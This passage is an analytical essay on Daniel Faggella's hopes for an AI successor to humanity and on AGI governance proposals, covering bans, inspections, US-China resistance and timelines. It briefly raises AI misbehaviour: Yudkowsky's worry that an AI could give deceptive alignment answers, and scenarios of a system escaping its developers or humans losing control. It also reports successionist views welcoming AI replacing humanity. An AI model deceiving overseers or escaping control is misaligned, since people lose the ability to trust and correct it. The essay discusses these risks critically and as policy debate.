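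Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who received the Turing Award in 2025, is equally relaxed about succession. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an interview in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reprints a similar remark that Faggella made to the Wall Street Journal, in which he insisted, with an expletive, that opposable thumbs will not forever be the locus of moral value.

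But denying that DNA is sacred only removes one objection to replacing people. It gives no reason to think any particular replacement would be good, and neither does Sutton's comparison with children. Parents have very good reason to believe their child is conscious, since it is the same kind of creature as they are. They also raise it for about eighteen years before letting it run its own life, which is less power than a successor to humanity would have. If AIs are like children, that seems to be an argument for the slower pace Faggella wants.

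Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious beings have an important role in the universe. This is a good objection to anyone who is indifferent to human extinction. Faggella can answer that consciousness matters wherever it occurs, in humans as well as in other beings. He must then count the loss of human lives as a harm, which gives him another reason not to hurry.

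Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, does not want humanity to have a successor. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he told the New York symposium. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. They could still support the same slowdown for now, since Faggella thinks it may make sense to keep people at the centre for a while.

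Faggella and Carson would disagree once somebody built a machine that passed whatever test the delay had produced. Faggella would then want to consider letting it take over, while Carson would presumably want to keep it as a tool, even though it would have feelings. Continuations warns against both giving full human rights to machines that don't have human-level consciousness and enslaving billions of new conscious beings. It considers the second mistake more likely because people have been so arrogant about their own position. Carson therefore has a use for a test of consciousness too, because without one he can't know which machines it is acceptable to own.

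### Might conflict produce a better successor?

Faggella admits that ungoverned conflict might produce a more capable AI, which is awkward for his case. In the governance essay on Emerj's website, he adds that such an AI would be much better able to survive, learn and populate the galaxy, and that no one can tell which paths would lead to more suffering.

If moral value reliably followed from capability, Faggella ought to welcome the conflict. He can avoid that conclusion because he requires a successor to be conscious, and an unfeeling machine might win a war. His case for a slowdown is weaker when it comes to open-ended growth. Surviving and learning are a large part of what he means by autopoiesis, and competition may well favour them, while a cautious international project might produce something conscious and gentle but stagnant.

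An accelerationist could add that competition has produced consciousness before. Natural selection produced animals that feel, with no governing body and no theory of what feeling is. But it took billions of years, and many of the lineages it produced, such as bacteria, show no sign of feeling anything. An AI race might allow only one or two attempts. Since nobody knows which property of living brains gave rise to experience, nobody can say whether a contest between computer programs would favour that property.

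But if the war he fears killed everyone before any machine could maintain itself, there would be no successor. Conflict might therefore improve any successor that emerges while making it less likely that one does.

If people can't tell which path leads to less suffering, they can't estimate *p* or *q* with any confidence, and the strong case for delay fails. A weaker case remains, because people can usually go ahead after waiting but can't go back and wait once they have raced to AGI.

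Faggella ends the essay with Alexander the Great, who supposedly said on his deathbed that his kingdom should go "to the strongest", and comments that Alexander was right. This may be correct as a prediction about AGI, and it is a good reason to want governance, since the strongest machine may not be a worthy one. It is less accurate for Alexander's kingdom. His generals fought over it for about forty years and broke it up, so none of them inherited the whole.

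## Whether the great powers could coordinate: his interviews on AGI governance

A slowdown would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined it. Faggella's essays leave open how to bring them in, and in November 2024 he began interviewing people with their own ideas about it for AGI Governance, a series on The Trajectory. It opened with The Trajectory's *Sébastien Krier* (2024), an interview with a policy specialist at Google DeepMind, and had reached its twelfth episode by 2026. Faggella builds the series around four questions:

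1. How important is AGI governance now, on a scale from 1 to 10?
2. What should it attempt to do?
3. What might it look like in practice?
4. What should innovators and regulators do now?

The plan in Faggella's essays begins with nations agreeing on ultimate goals, but none of these four questions mentions those goals. He discusses what should come after humanity in his Worthy Successor series, so a guest who wants no successor can still answer all four.

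### Ban it, or make people cleverer first

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants to stop the race altogether. Two months before his Trajectory interview, subtitled "A Human-First AI Future", he set out his plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024), written with three colleagues. Countries would first pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The laws would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, and governments would license the largest training runs. Countries would then create international bodies to keep rivalry from undoing the national laws. People would develop much more powerful AI only after that, and they would keep control of it.

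The Trajectory released *Connor Leahy*, subtitled "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race", two weeks after the Miotti interview. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture at the time and has since become ControlAI's US director. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he argues for banning superintelligence outright because nobody understands it. In Technology & Security's *AI, AGI, governance and tech power with Connor Leahy*, he compares AGI governance to the moratorium on human cloning.

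Cloning is an encouraging precedent in one way, because China has shown that it will punish its own scientists for forbidden reproductive experiments. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui for editing the genes of babies. But countries that renounced cloning gave up very little, because cloning people doesn't help an army win battles and no company was about to earn billions from it.

Faggella would disagree with Miotti only about what should happen after the ban, when Faggella would want to let a worthy successor take over. He thinks nobody can stop the technology for good, but a twenty-year ban would only slow it, so he could support one without giving up his long-term hopes.

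Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wants a halt but would use the time differently. He has long argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that does what its makers intend, and that a failed attempt would kill everyone. He thinks asking an AI to solve the problem wouldn't help, because people couldn't tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong or deceptive one. The Trajectory's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* presents human augmentation as a safer path. The idea is to raise the intelligence of some people, who would at least start out with human motives, and let them work on the problem.

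If augmentation means children born with favourable genes, the halt has to last the twenty years or more they will need to grow up. To enforce it, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

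Faggella's essays never specify a penalty, so Yudkowsky's proposal of airstrikes fills a gap. But airstrikes are a credible threat mainly against small countries, because bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start the war that Faggella wants governance to prevent. Augmentation might also be harder to share than Yudkowsky's plan requires. Faggella listed brain enhancement among the things nations would fight over, and if augmented scientists were as useful as Yudkowsky hopes, each government would want more of them than its rival had.

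### Companies first, or companies as the problem

Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, expects more from business. The Trajectory's *Craig Mundie* is about how governance could grow from the bottom up, through commercial pressure and cooperation between companies in different countries. An airline that flies to both Shanghai and Chicago, for example, would want AI that behaves predictably in both places. If enough such customers refused to buy anything else, suppliers would have to agree on standards, which governments could eventually turn into law.

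In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), Mundie called for industry and government leaders to reach a treaty-like agreement on the use of AI. He also thinks AI could help write the rules. He told the podcast 3 Takeaways that people should think of AI as a new species living alongside them. Each society would decide how to organise itself, and somebody would then have to reconcile the different rules. He thinks AI would do this better than humans because the task has so many dimensions. This assumes that the AI is already trustworthy, and Beijing and Washington would each be unlikely to let the other's model draft the compromise.

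Commercial pressure also works best for faults that customers notice, such as a failure in an airline's booking system. The airline has no particular reason to care whether its supplier is secretly training a far more powerful system.

Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, regards competition as the source of the danger. In *Aza Raskin*, a 2026 episode of The Trajectory, he argues that a technology which confers new power starts a race to exploit it, and that such races tend to end badly unless the competitors coordinate. He has experience of one such race, among social media companies. He designed infinite scroll, the feature that keeps feeding a phone user more posts, and has since said that he regrets it. A company that made its feed less absorbing would have lost users to the others, so none had much reason to do it alone. Faggella refers Raskin's listeners to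 the episode with Mundie, who relies on the market to produce the restraint that Raskin thinks it punishes.

The Center for Humane Technology hopes to change those incentives through a mass movement large enough to counter trillions of dollars. Tristan Harris, another of its co-founders, says that people first have to "break the trance of inevitability", because believing that nothing can be done helps to bring about the bad future. This criticism is awkward for Faggella, who thinks minds beyond humans are coming. He can reply that the date is still open, but a government that believes AGI is certain to arrive has a stronger motive to build it first. A mass movement would also have far more influence in Washington than in Beijing.

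Mike Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit from 2018 to 2022, was the second guest in the series. The Trajectory released his episode on 29 November 2024. In a 2018 study for the Pentagon, he and Pavneet Singh warned that Chinese investors were getting access to American start-ups working on AI and other military technologies, and recommended tighter controls. If an American lead depends on keeping technology from China, then foreign inspectors are a risk, because they might pass on what they see. An agreement that satisfied the Pentagon would need inspections that reveal how much computing a laboratory does but very little about its methods.

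### His part in the Millennium Project's study

Faggella has also answered questions about AGI governance himself. Emerj's *Jumpstarting International AGI Governance* notes that he contributed to the Millennium Project's study of the subject. For the Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), researchers wrote 22 questions and collected views from 55 experts from the United States, China, Russia, Canada, Britain and the European Union. Some experts gave interviews or wrote answers, and the researchers took other views from statements already online.

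One question was how nations could build a system of global governance while they and their companies were in an "arms race". Emerj prints a statement by Yoshua Bengio beside it. He would start with rules in the United States, then have the United States and China agree on some standards, and end with a strongly enforced treaty. Bengio's order is more practical than Faggella's, since two governments can begin without waiting for the rest of the world. Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute suggests open sharing of research across borders and international bodies to enforce agreements, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Brown's study gives a good idea of how American officials would respond to the suggestion of sharing research openly.

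Emerj also quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on the six-month pause that the institute requested in 2023, which the laboratories didn't carry out. Tallinn said one benefit would be to learn whether a pause was possible, and that if the laboratories refused, people would know they needed stronger measures.

Faggella contributed answers to the project but did not write its recommendations. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, the project's director, Jerome Glenn, describes a later panel of nine experts that advised the UN General Assembly. Its members included Bengio, Tallinn and Lan Xue of China, but not Faggella. The panel asked for an observatory to track AGI research, a system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. Glenn wants an agency and national licensing systems within three years.

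### Why Washington and Beijing resist

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, gives different reasons for American and Chinese resistance. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to let a treaty constrain them. At present it would rather shield them from any regulation. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to the training process or to its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves.

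China's objection is easier to work around, because inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without seeing any model weights. The American objection is harder, because if a country expects to win, better inspection technology doesn't give it a reason to stop.

Another problem for Faggella's steering proposal is that he modelled it on the Sustainable Development Goals, and Wilkinson and colleagues see the United States moving away from those goals and from multilateral projects in general. Inspectors would also need far more money than regulators have now. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

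The American and Chinese governments can agree on some things. In November 2024, the day after Faggella's series began, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Glenn points out that the UN General Assembly has adopted one AI resolution proposed by the United States and another proposed by China. The American resolution was about using AI for development, and the Chinese one was about helping other countries build AI capacity. But none of these agreements required either country to give up anything it had planned.

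The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had the same weakness. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

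OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though their own government did not. Mundie could find this somewhat encouraging, but Google and Meta did not sign, and the companies that did promised little that would slow them down. Faggella had predicted a similar outcome in his SDGs essay, with powerful countries opposing governance while some of their companies embraced it early.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had already called AI an existential threat at Davos in January 2024. Guterres can call meetings and shame governments, but he can't force either power to accept inspectors.

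### Whether a crisis would help

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over a system, though they don't hope for one. They note that governments that had ignored experts' warnings for years have sometimes acted quickly after a disaster. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, for instance, countries negotiated a convention on reporting nuclear accidents and brought it into force in six months. The opportunity passes once attention shifts, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed red lines, and to set up back-channels between rivals.

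Chernobyl is a favorable precedent, however, because the new convention required countries to report accidents but not to give up any reactors. Hiroshima is less encouraging. The city's destruction showed everyone how dangerous atomic weapons were, and the Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own bomb project. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

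Much would therefore depend on the kind of disaster. If an AI system escaped its developers and damaged several countries, governments might see it as a shared accident, like Chernobyl. If one country used AI to disable another's defences, every rival would see how much it needed the same capability. If people lost control of a system far cleverer than they are, that might leave nobody able to negotiate.

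This kind of preparation suits the transparency half of Faggella's plan, because diplomats can draft a ban and a list of inspection rights in advance and keep them until they are needed. But they could not agree on the ultimate goals of intelligent life in the few months before attention moved elsewhere.

### From 2040 to 2027

Faggella's essays assumed that very powerful AI would become viable around 2040 to 2060. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, argued in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, the project sharply shortened its forecasts. Every author now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35%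 and 65%.

The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast could easily be wrong. It also concerns AI that outperforms experts, while Faggella mostly has in mind AI far beyond that. But even if the forecast is ten years too early, AI would still outperform experts before 2040. If AI then does the research, it might not take long to get from expert level to far beyond human.

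Faggella's plan is hard to adapt to the change. Nations would settle their ultimate goals and the more distant future before discussing the period 20 to 60 years ahead. Counting from 2019, that period began in 2039, just before he expected powerful AI. It now begins in 2046, almost two decades after the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake human researchers. Negotiators who followed his order might still be discussing the 22nd century when that happens. The Sustainable Development Goals took three years to negotiate, even though they aren't binding.

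A ban and inspections would have to come before the discussion of distant futures, reversing the original order. If Miotti's twenty years began now, they would last until about 2046, giving people roughly as much time as Faggella originally thought they had. But Faggella relied on slow technological progress to give diplomats those decades, whereas now they would have to agree on a slowdown to get them. Kokotajlo has also proposed a way to delay superintelligence, which he discussed with Lawfare under the title "AI 2040: Plan A".

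The shorter timetable does help inspectors in one way. Wilkinson and colleagues name Nvidia and TSMC as the makers of the chips used for frontier models, and if a treaty were signed soon, inspectors could still track production through a few such companies. By 2045, many more factories might be able to make chips good enough for AGI.
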